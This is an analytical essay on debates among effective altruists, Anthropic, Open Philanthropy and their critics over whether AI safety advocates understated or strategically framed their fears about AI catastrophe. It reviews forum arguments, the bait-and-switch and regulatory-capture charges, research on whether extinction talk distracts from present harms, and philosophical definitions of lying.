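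Shlegeris thought Bensinger's charge of refusing to speculate was a reasonable if simple description of Anthropic's leaders, and that it was somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of a double standard of proof. He thought neither accusation fitted Open Philanthropy's former AI staff, who had spent years trying to think through the dangers of superintelligence in detail. Nor did he think the claim about playing down fears fitted either group well. He had never felt any pressure from the Open Philanthropy staff to play down his own concerns, and he thought Anthropic's leaders did not really see themselves as coordinating with others worried about AI safety.

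Shlegeris believed that Amodei sincerely put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, though he thought this figure was indefensible. The figure is compatible with the 25% that Alexander quoted, because things could go very badly without AI escaping human control. Alexander later said he thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. If Shlegeris is right about what Amodei believes, Amodei may be wrong to speak calmly in public about misaligned AI, but he is not understating his fears.

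At least one other person at Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, had been blunt in public. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum, he discussed Yudkowsky's message that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Yudkowsky suspected that EAs preferred softer wording because of what one can say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that his own view since 2010 had also begun "If anyone builds superintelligence", but with a condition about the circumstances. He wrote that he was speaking for himself, since Open Philanthropy had no single view.

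Shlegeris conceded one point to the critics. He wrote, without naming anyone, that some EAs equivocate and are shy about their beliefs, though this is less true of the former Open Philanthropy staff than of many others.

His evidence was that he knew these people and talked with them regularly. He suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours discussing the subject with them, possibly in his whole life, and he advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's claims about other people's beliefs. He recognised that his friends might privately agree with Bensinger's account and deny it in public. In that case, somebody would have to weigh confusing private evidence, and he doubted that it would support Bensinger.

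Shlegeris had corrected Bensinger before, over his response to Will MacAskill's short, critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MacAskill called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important" in the review, but Bensinger published a reply that treated him as fairly content with how things were going. Bensinger later explained that he had barely noticed the phrase and thought it might have been a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000.

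Shlegeris told Bensinger that MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, found the situation scary, and thought the AI companies reckless. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but he also thought MacAskill had been "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y", since one sentence in favour of being able to slow AI down would have prevented the mistake. Shlegeris disagreed, because he thought a reviewer could fairly concentrate on the book's central claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if current trends continued.

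MacAskill had not confirmed Shlegeris's account of his views when the two men discussed it, so the episode does not establish what he believed. But it shows that a critic who expects spin can mistake a sincere worry for politeness.

### Habryka on current leaders and funding

Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending people who were not Bensinger's main targets. He agreed that Bensinger's description was something of a straw man, but found it reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders. He guessed that it was also reasonably accurate for Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, and for the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said these people held an enormous share of the authority in EA.

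Shlegeris answered that the leaders did not agree with one another. He did not think that Berger or Amodei expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon. Habryka replied that Berger accepted the possibility in the abstract but thought it improper to speculate about it without data, which was very close to what Bensinger had described. Shlegeris and Habryka were both reporting what they thought Berger believed, and neither quoted him.

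Another commenter objected that Berger's opinions were weak evidence about decisions Open Philanthropy had made years earlier under other people. Habryka thought a successor's beliefs were better evidence than a founder's of the general mood around an organisation.

They also argued over whether Anthropic and EA should be grouped together. Habryka estimated that Anthropic employed about 55% of the safety talent in EA, using his own spreadsheets and weighting people by ability. Another commenter doubted the estimate. The movement of senior people is easier to check. Karnofsky had gone to Anthropic, and Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Carlsmith showed his announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. People who work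 for a company may well defer to it, as Habryka argued, but you can't tell from a count of employees how many of them do.

Habryka's most serious claim was that Coefficient Giving's funding decisions had been "very centrally" about punishing people who did not communicate strategically in the way Dustin Moskovitz wanted. He said that organisers had used the same standard to decide whom to invite to some gatherings, and that the funder had cut off almost everyone who campaigned directly. Shlegeris thought this was a poor summary of Coefficient Giving's actions, but he said it "really sucks" that it had stopped funding Lightcone, Habryka's organisation.

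Habryka had dealt with the funder for years, so he knew it well, but he had also lost money because of its decision. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had said publicly that it was leaving a handful of causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Moskovitz declined to list the individual decisions because he thought critics would attack any extra information, and he preferred to be "less legible". Outsiders therefore have little to check Habryka's account against.

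If the account is right, people who needed grants risked losing funding by speaking candidly, which could explain a good deal of silence. It would not show that the funder was trying to move the Overton window, since a donor may dislike blunt talk simply because it embarrasses him.

### The search for a quotation from Cotra

Habryka and Shlegeris came closest to testing the charge when they argued about Ajeya Cotra. Habryka said that a few years earlier Cotra had said things that resembled refusing to speculate and playing down fears, two of the attitudes on Bensinger's list. He said Karnofsky had said similar things ten years earlier. Shlegeris didn't remember Cotra saying anything like that and thought Habryka might be misremembering or giving her words a strained interpretation.

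Shlegeris asked ChatGPT to look through Cotra's writing, starting with her long report on when AI might transform the world. The closest match he saw was a set of caveats in which she called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view. She also asked people not to share it widely for the time being "in a low bandwidth way".

Habryka pointed out that ChatGPT had also found "clear resonances" with Bensinger's list. He then asked it to restate the two attitudes in language someone might endorse. When he checked Cotra's writing against the new wording, he got a qualified yes for the refusal to speculate and a strong yes for playing down fears.

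But ChatGPT's rewording changed the accusation. Bensinger had described people coordinating to play down their concerns as much as possible. ChatGPT's version described people being selective and disciplined in how they presented those concerns, as nearly everyone who speaks in public tries to be.

One of ChatGPT's examples came from a podcast interview in which Cotra recalled a concern that a report that looked too slick or official might make more people want to build powerful AI. Shlegeris said this did not support Habryka's claim, and Habryka agreed it was largely irrelevant. Someone who holds back a report for that reason fears speeding up AI, as MIRI's writers do, and isn't necessarily trying to look moderate.

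Habryka accepted that the search had found no clear quotation, though he didn't think ChatGPT's search had been very thorough. He still remembered a strong impression from the time and offered to look for the evidence himself. He was only about 75% confident that the evidence was in Cotra's published writing rather than in conversations or private documents. He stressed that he had no such complaint about her now. The exchange ended without a quotation from either Cotra or Karnofsky.

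### Bensinger's test

Bensinger wrote a long answer to Alexander on X before seeing what Shlegeris and Habryka were saying. He considered it much clearer than his first post, which he now called sloppy. He no longer cared whether Amodei or Anthropic had ever said anything frightening, since anyone who looks hard enough can find a quotation. He asked what Anthropic's statements convey on average, weighted by how visible the company tries to make them, and whether that is enough to inform people who know nothing about the danger.

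Bensinger thought that by this standard, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" counted for little. He argued that hardly anyone outside the field would understand the phrase, that Amodei had given the number only because somebody asked, and that Anthropic had not put a warning on its front page or urged the public to write to Congress. He agreed that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI or an average corporation, but thought a company building something so dangerous should have to meet a far higher standard.

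He thought Anthropic was careful "in exactly the wrong direction", because it worried about sounding alarmist when it should have worried about sounding reassuring. He did not object to careful phrasing itself or ask Anthropic to call the situation hopeless. He said a company could think it had a chance of making superintelligence safe and still pass.

The most damaging statement he cited was Amodei's remark to lawmakers that "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. Amodei thought it might be best to address them indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks as practice. Bensinger replied that nobody who expected powerful AI as soon as Amodei did could call its risks distant.

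This remark is the closest thing to a plan for raising the subject in stages that anyone quoted in the dispute. But Amodei was describing the plan to the people it was meant for. If he understated anything, it was how soon the danger might arrive. Judging that would require knowing what he expected when he made the remark, and Bensinger did not date it.

Bensinger also relied on Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic had the problem under control, and he expected that many of the company's safety staff did not believe this. He suspected that Amodei was recommending a second-best policy because there was so little political will. He wanted Amodei to say so, as Karnofsky had in 2023, and to distinguish his recommendations from what a reasonable government should do.

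Weighting statements by visibility is better than trading quotations. It stops a company from taking credit for a warning that almost nobody saw, and it should also stop a critic from condemning a company for one careless sentence. But Bensinger did not carry out the test. He contrasted two statements he had made up, one panicked and the other cheerful and full of emoji, and left readers to decide which sounded more like Anthropic. A fair test would need a sample of what the company publishes, a measure of how prominent each item is, and some agreement on what the public ought to know.

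People would find it hard to agree on that last point, because it depends on how great the danger is. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely will tend to fail Bensinger's test even when saying exactly what they believe. The test measures how well a speaker informs the public, and it can't show whether the speaker is being candid.

### What each side conceded

After reading Shlegeris's criticism, Bensinger apologised for making his attack on EA sound harsher than he intended, for seeming to condemn everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and for giving the impression that he was relying mainly on first-hand conversations. He said many of its current and former staff had very reasonable views. He called his phrase about Amodei and "Open-Phil-ish people" "needlessly confusing and sloppy", because it mixed the present opinions of a few leaders with habits that he suspected went back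 to choices EA's leaders had made years before. He also wrote that it hadn't helped to put his own sarcastic objections into what looked like summaries of their views.

Bensinger still thought much of the broader criticism was correct, but he was no longer sure whom to blame. He thought the caution he disliked might have come from people around Open Philanthropy, from EAs in Oxford, or from MIRI and its circle. He remembered early speeches on the theme "Keep EA Weird" and thought some of the problem might have developed against the wishes of EA's leaders.

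Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a communications strategy of undermining EAs. He had seen several of its communications staff attack EAs and assumed this was MIRI's policy, until Yudkowsky said it was not. He now directed his complaint at PauseAI, Bensinger and, less certainly, Yudkowsky. Someone familiar with how PauseAI's British branch worked replied that it spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates.

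Habryka had already come to believe that people one level below the leaders held more reasonable views than he once thought, and that those views had surprisingly little effect on what their organisations did. He did not retract his statements about funding, and Shlegeris did not accept them.

Bensinger and Alexander still disagreed sharply about Amodei. Alexander thought Amodei had done an "okay job" of handling his uncertainty and might yet become a full ally. Bensinger accused Anthropic of years of misleading public messages. Neither persuaded the other about MIRI's part in starting the AI race.

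One commenter thought the two original posts were about equally wrong, and that most people would have been better off seeing neither. Another, who briefs officials in Europe, thought the argument missed the main problem, since by his estimate about 88% of the policymakers he dealt with had never discussed the risk in any form. Habryka and Shlegeris disagreed about how EA would receive Alexander's post. Habryka guessed that about 75% of the people with an opinion would side with it, while Shlegeris expected the leaders it defended to dislike it.

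## What did critics outside the movement make of it?

Most critics outside the movement complain that EA talked too much about extinction and used planned persuasion to push a danger they consider far-fetched into public debate. Bensinger had the opposite complaint, that people in EA said too little about extinction.

Both complaints can be about the same person. Suppose someone believed in 2015 that AI was the world's most important problem but talked to newcomers about malaria, then warned Congress about extinction in 2023. A critic who shares her fears would say she held back what she believed for eight years. A critic who thinks extinction is science fiction would say, judging by the harm AI is doing now, that her warning was an exaggeration she had spent eight years preparing. Both critics think she planned what to say, so more evidence of her planning won't settle their disagreement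 about how dangerous AI is.

The movement's structure makes outsiders more suspicious. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes work on extreme AI risk as an elite-led project that began with a small group of private donors. Campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, by contrast, presented their subjects early on as problems for all of society.

### The bait-and-switch charge

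Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that EA's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. She says they attracted people with charities that fight poverty and then steered them towards AI risk. Her evidence is mostly old posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion site where several future EA leaders wrote. Many of the same posts appear, often at greater length, in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023), a study by a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp.

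The most damaging post is a 2011 reply to a high-school student, who had noticed that the careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A user called utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources to that cause if an excellent opportunity arose. Utilitymonster claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, which asked its members to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Gleiberman found that nobody on the site questioned this, although several people who would have known whether it was true were posting there.

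This was a plan to say less at first and more later. But when the student asked on a public site, utilitymonster also said that Giving What We Can's most committed members were heavily interested in existential risk, and guessed that 10–15% of its ordinary members were too. People who saw only the organisation's public materials would not have known to ask.

Will MacAskill is the only named founder of EA whose posts Weiss-Blatt quotes. In June 2012 he wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. That November he wrote that existential risk dwarfs global poverty if you take those arguments seriously, but that saving a life in a poor country was still a good thing. In both posts he was describing how people change their minds, not asking anyone to hide anything.

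Some of the clearest advice to keep quiet came from Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered to him only because it eventually drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. Techdirt's quotation omits a clause, included in Gleiberman's, in which Yudkowsky also rules out animal welfare as the public face. With the clause included, the remark looks more like general advice on publicity. Also in 2015, Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed on being "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

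Alexander's post fits poorly with his 2026 statement that he had not seen EAs be particularly shy about their beliefs. Yudkowsky's posts support Bensinger's later suspicion that some of EA's caution came from MIRI's own circle. Bensinger himself was unsure in 2016. He suggested that something between malaria nets and AI, such as preventing pandemics, might make a better public face, and that a young movement might gain more from people who could take strange ideas seriously.

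Weiss-Blatt reads too much into some of her quotations. She presents Habryka as saying that EA should keep supporting other causes only to protect its image. But he wrote that abandoning them would break "implicit promises that the EA community has made to the external world". Keeping a promise is a reason to continue funding those causes even if doing so does nothing for EA's image.

Members disagree about whether anyone misled them. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that introductory articles used examples from global poverty even when their authors gave only to MIRI. That year an anonymous member who had worked for an EA organisation recalled people saying, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to attract newcomers. But another member, who took several years to accept the case for focusing on existential risk, wrote in 2022 that they "never felt duped". By 2019 an EA guide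 to conversations was advising members to mention a wide range of causes, so that nobody would come for one and find a meeting about another.

The posts show that influential people wanted to keep AI risk in the background while EA recruited, and that some recruits later felt tricked. They do not show that the founders agreed to this approach from the start, or that anyone spent money donated for bed nets on AI. By 2016, Open Philanthropy had publicly made AI safety a priority and 80,000 Hours was listing AI among the world's most pressing problems. Keeping AI risk in the background also would not shift the Overton window on it.

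### Gleiberman's two versions of EA

Gleiberman concludes more broadly that EA has had a public version, about giving effectively to the poor, and a core version, about AI and the far future, both expressed in the same words. Her claim depends less on any single post. She followed EA's online discussions for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from the three forums.

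Gleiberman gives "impartiality" as an example of a word that newcomers and committed members understand differently. Newcomers take it to mean that a child in a distant country matters as much as a child next door, while committed members mainly take it to mean that people who may live millions of years from now matter as much as people alive today. She calls the shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge" because someone who accepts the first meaning can be led to the second in small steps.

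She also has evidence of what leaders did in public. Nick Beckstead, who helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, was writing a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future while he told reporters about giving to the distant poor. This is better evidence than a stranger's advice on a forum, though someone can campaign sincerely on poverty while writing a thesis about something else. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the idea of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold", and that his new book made the case that would have persuaded him ten years earlier. But ten years earlier he was already telling LessWrong readers that the arguments about existential risk had large implications. Either he had not yet accepted those arguments, or he later made his conversion sound slower than it was.

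Gleiberman interviewed no members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant she had to infer their motives. She also prioritized posts about recruitment and how to talk about EA, so her sample was bound to include a lot of discussion of messaging. We can't tell from it how much of EA's conversation was about messaging, or whether other charities plan their messages any less.

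### Advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It described a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and quoted critics who saw a conflict of interest. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI, relied on three senators in particular, and each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

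The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for fellows in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows and started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, later answered similar criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon said that it took no policy positions, did not screen applicants for ideology, and let host offices decide what fellows worked on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some of its fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

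A funder can influence policy by choosing who gets a job, without telling that person what to say. Horizon's claim that it doesn't screen applicants for their views is therefore the important part of its answer, and someone could test it by comparing the views of the people it accepts and rejects. The results of the fellows' work are harder to interpret. Two of them worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy supported by many EAs but also by national security hawks with no interest in extinction risk.

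Paying for staff is also a different strategy from moving the Overton window, because an adviser can persuade a senator in private while the public still thinks the idea is absurd. Politico's report is evidence that EA money bought access, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone softened or exaggerated their beliefs.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics in Politico's coverage feared that attention to distant dangers would delay rules on the AI systems that companies were already selling. The journal Nature had made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes Nature's editors as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

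AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, published a fuller version of this criticism in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter. They object to ranking risks by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because nothing that affects only people alive today can then compete. They think work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but not while one side uses a calculation that always puts its own concern first.

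Critics also argue that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies. The companies keep profiting as long as AI stays under control, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, they can point to their safety research and avoid answering for discrimination or manipulation.

The objection to the arithmetic applies only to people who rely on it. Someone who cares only about people alive now can still put extinction first if they think AI could kill everyone within twenty years. On funding, Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that safety research was well funded, but not that work on present harms lost money as a result. In November 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

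Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Critics say such talk has increased investment in AI and led to laws aimed at future systems, among other effects. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and would also explain the growing fear. On legislation, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

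Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the crowding-out claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Their Californian example is also weaker than it looks. The governor kept paying attention to present harms, but the people worried about catastrophe lost in that case, so it can't show what would happen if they won.

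The best direct test measured public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that only their content would differ. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and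 how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased it. In the second, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only sign that the headlines drew attention away from those harms. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

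The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story about extinction makes ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

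### The regulatory-capture charge

Industry figures and US officials think the warnings have led to too much regulation. They argue that the warnings frighten lawmakers into requiring licences and tests, which a large company can afford and a small one can't. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules that suit it better than its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

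The attacks grew much louder in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted new calls for AI reform. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster", according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The administration also ran a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, which Gold (2026) described for Semafor in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Some critics said these attacks were also a distraction from growing public concern about AI, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

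The charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Karnofsky, who favoured licences for large training runs, had a financial interest in two companies that could have obtained them. But a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would burden the largest companies, as would a halt. The charge fits OpenAI especially poorly because its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a political fund that Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* places at the forefront of the industry's campaign against AI laws.

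The people who accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread the claim. Johnston grants that many well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. The same scepticism applies to companies that would rather have no rules.

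The capture charge also conflicts with part of the crowding-out complaint. Nature's editors thought that talk of doom weakened calls for regulation, while Sacks thought it led to too much regulation. Both could be right about different laws, if companies welcomed licences for future systems but escaped rules on discrimination. To show this, a critic would need to name the laws and identify who gained from them.

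### Does planning a message show that the speaker doesn't believe it?

Calling the warnings a hoax goes further than calling them strategic, because it implies that the people giving them don't believe them. The bait-and-switch evidence suggests that they do. If EAs used malaria to recruit people for work on AI risk, it was because they thought AI risk mattered more. Brennan complained that people who wrote articles about poverty gave their own money to MIRI. A critic can't easily argue both that EAs hid their real concern about AI for years and that the concern is fake.

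Gleiberman documents the planning in more detail than anyone else but has no doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. Manheim also accepts that some people in the movement were very worried.

Sincere people plan their messages too. A doctor who tests which leaflet persuades more patients to stop smoking still believes that smoking kills. To show that a speaker is insincere, a critic needs evidence of something a sincere person would be unlikely to do, such as telling colleagues privately that the danger is trivial. None of the forum posts contains anything close to that. Some people have also given something up to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise the industry freely.

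Executives' motives are harder to judge. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of talk about extinction, distrusts people who warn about AI while investing heavily in it. Marketing could explain their warnings, but so could a sincere fear of AI combined with the belief, which Amodei says he holds, that rivals will build the technology anyway.

If a speaker plans their words for effect, a calm or alarmed tone is weaker evidence of what they think, which gives listeners a reason to discount what they say. Listeners can still examine the speaker's reasons for thinking AI dangerous, which are no better or worse for being part of a campaign.

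## Is it dishonest to say less, or ask for less, than you believe?

A speaker can believe everything they say and still mislead listeners about what they think. In their October 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the start-up Conjecture accused much of the AI safety world of doing this deliberately. The essay came out a few days before Karnofsky wrote that he would pause AI if it were up to him.

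### Leahy and Alfour's charge

Leahy and Alfour had discussed a pause with investors, politicians and people who work on AI safety. They wrote that too many of these people reasoned in four steps:

1. It would be great to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), but it isn't feasible.
2. So I will argue for what I think is feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
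3. Because of the Overton window, people will take me less seriously on the feasible policy if I admit to an extreme belief or back an infeasible one.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, but I will avoid outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour thought that people who reason like this are still lying. In their view, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever they intend and however it feels.

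Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies (RSPs). They said many people loudly supported RSPs but spoke much less about their private belief that a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI. As a result, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that they were in a minority, and that most people in AI safety saw an acceptable way to continue towards AGI. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, had called its version of the proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

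The complaint was therefore partly that people who keep quiet make it harder for others to speak candidly, because one person calling for a halt looks like a crank and is easier to dismiss than fifty doing so together. Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. They hoped that safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the message, followed by the company leaders who believed it.

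The essay quotes no private conversation and names nobody who admitted to the four steps, so readers can judge the reasoning but not how common it was.

### Which replies succeed?

A commenter on the EA Forum, whom others in the thread call Daniel, objected that Leahy and Alfour had redefined "lie" so that their opponents had to defend a loaded word. Daniel agreed that hiding one's beliefs in this way is misleading and perhaps dishonest, but said most people would not call it a lie. This is a sound objection to the essay's title but not to most of its argument, which would still be a serious complaint if "misleading" replaced "lying" throughout. Another commenter accused Daniel of fussing over style. Daniel answered that loaded definitions make it harder for people to tell who is right.

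Daniel's other objection was about policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because $15 can pass, and that is honest unless they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause AI but that RSPs are the best thing to ask for in ours. Daniel was right that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest in itself, so the first two of the four steps are honest.

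The comparison helps less with the last two steps, where the speaker hides the preference, and it leaves out how people were using RSPs. People assume that a campaigner for $15 would be happy with more, and a rise to $15 is progress towards $20. A campaigner who privately wanted $20 but publicly called the people asking for it extremists would be misleading the public and making things harder for people who shared that view. Leahy and Alfour accused people of something close to this.

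The critics did not show that ARC's staff had said or asked for less than they believed. On LessWrong, one defender argued that calling a policy a pragmatic middle ground does not imply that nothing better exists. Another user replied that the phrase suggests a halt is not sensible enough to argue about, and that ARC had given no argument against one. The defender then weakened the claim, saying the phrase "doesn't strongly imply" that nothing better exists, and agreed that ARC should have admitted the question was open.

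A third objection was that the silent people might disagree that a pause was necessary. Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". He thought many of the people it criticised believed that other policies could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they were not hiding a belief that only a pause would work. He still thought people and organisations should state their views on AI risk clearly, and that it was "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

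Christiano's case supports this objection. Leahy and Alfour had called his the "loudest silence" and said that anyone could easily prove them wrong by writing down their own beliefs. At about the same time, Christiano published a statement he had written the week before because several people had asked for one. He thought that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could do so through a long, enforced global pause that also covered some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about pausing large training runs in the West alone, because development might move to places with laxer rules and then catch up quickly. He said he did not think he had ever hidden his views.

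His answer also shows that the sentence Leahy and Alfour wanted everyone to sign is ambiguous. "In a saner world, we would stop" can mean that governments should stop now, or only that they should stop if every other government did too. One commenter said most serious people in the field think that we should shut everything down, that we can't, and that trying and failing might make extinction more likely, so they don't know what to advocate. Someone who thinks this is undecided, and may not be hiding anything by saying nothing about a halt.

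Another commenter thought people had a duty to be open about the danger, but not about every policy that would remove it in theory. The commenter compared this to climate change, arguing that scientists helped by saying that warming was real, but that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth did harm, even though halving consumption by magic would probably solve the problem. This is a reasonable limit on what experts should volunteer, but it does not excuse an adviser who keeps quiet about the danger itself.

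Some people were happy to say what Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say. One supporter of RSPs wrote that they would "absolutely press" a button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, though they saw little point in making everyone say so. Another user pointed out that this supporter had already written a post about RSPs whose first sentence praised campaigning for a pause.

The weakest part of the charge was that people were "lying for personal gain". Leahy and Alfour counted influence as a personal gain even if the speaker sought it to prevent a catastrophe. A LessWrong user who agreed with most of the essay replied that hardly anyone uses the phrase that way. Readers would predictably conclude that the accused were selfish, which the essay had not shown, so the phrase would itself be a lie by Leahy and Alfour's own definition.

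### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers mostly use "lie" as Daniel does. According to the standard definition in *Lying and Deception*, a philosophy paper, you lie if you say something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone. Some philosophers now drop the intention to deceive, but they still require the speaker to say something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) therefore concludes that nobody can lie by omission. Silence can be a lie only if people have agreed in advance that it will stand for a statement, as when a spy arranges that no signal means no danger.

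Deception covers much more than lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes true statements that mislead, actions that give a false impression, and deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. Deception can be accidental, but a deliberate deceiver wants the other person to believe something false. The researcher who talks to a legislator only about fraud and bad medical advice, so that he won't guess she expects extinction, is deceiving him without telling a lie.

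Alfour answered his critics in a second essay, *On Lies and Liars*. He defines a lie as communicating "anti-information", or information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omissions, misdirection and even accidents. His example is a colleague who sets and misses five deadlines in a row, promising each time that the new date is certain. Alfour calls the fifth promise a lie even if the colleague believed it, because the colleague would have seen the problem with a moment's reflection. He also thinks a perfectly honest person can spread lies by joining a group that has ready answers to every doubt and sincerely repeating them.

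On this definition, calling someone a liar means that their statements should be distrusted, but implies very little about their motives. The word therefore doesn't fit the original accusation well, which was that people knew what they believed and concealed it. Alfour allows exceptions. He would lie to a murderer to protect a friend, sees no harm in bluffing at games, and defends a famous person's right to lie about being gay.

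One critic told Alfour that omissions are not lies, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as "nothing but the truth". Alfour considered this the worst reply he had received. The critic had a point about the word "lie", but courts ask for "the whole truth" because a witness can mislead a jury badly by leaving things out.

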